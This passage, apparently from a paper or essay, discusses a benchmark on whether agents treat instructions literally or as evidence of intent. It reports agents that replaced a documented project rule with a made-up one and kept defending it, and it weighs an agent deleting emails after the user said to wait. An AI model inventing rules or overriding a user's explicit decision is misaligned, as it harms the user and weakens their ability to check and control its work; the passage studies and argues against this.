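Treating the instruction as evidence helped every strong model, but a complete instruction helped much more. The models often fixed the incident the user reported without finding the rule behind it. After a report, they met the requirement on the next try in 45% of cases and on the try after that in another 15%. In most of the remaining cases, the same model met the requirement when the instruction stated it, so the difficulty was working out the rule.

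These results are good evidence that an agent can miss what the user needs by following instructions literally. They are weaker evidence that agents should generally look beyond their instructions, because every partial instruction in the benchmark has hidden requirements. The experiment also has no condition where an agent follows a complete instruction literally, so it can't show whether the evidence prompt does harm when the instruction is complete.

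Liu and colleagues' analysis of 100 failures shows one way that acting on a guess about the user's intent could do harm. In 25 of them, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one it had made up, which it kept defending. A user can check an agent's work against the words of an instruction far more easily than against the agent's theory of what the user wanted. Following the words also makes the agent more predictable, which matters when the user isn't watching.

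The case for following an instruction literally is strongest when the instruction sets a limit. Deleting emails after the user has said to wait overrides an explicit decision, even if the agent has good evidence that the emails are worthless. Preventing double charges is different, because the owner would almost certainly want it and it contradicts nothing they said. If the agent is 95% sure that the user would approve of the deletion, but a wrong deletion is a loss of 100, the expected loss from going ahead is 5, while the loss from asking is still only 1.
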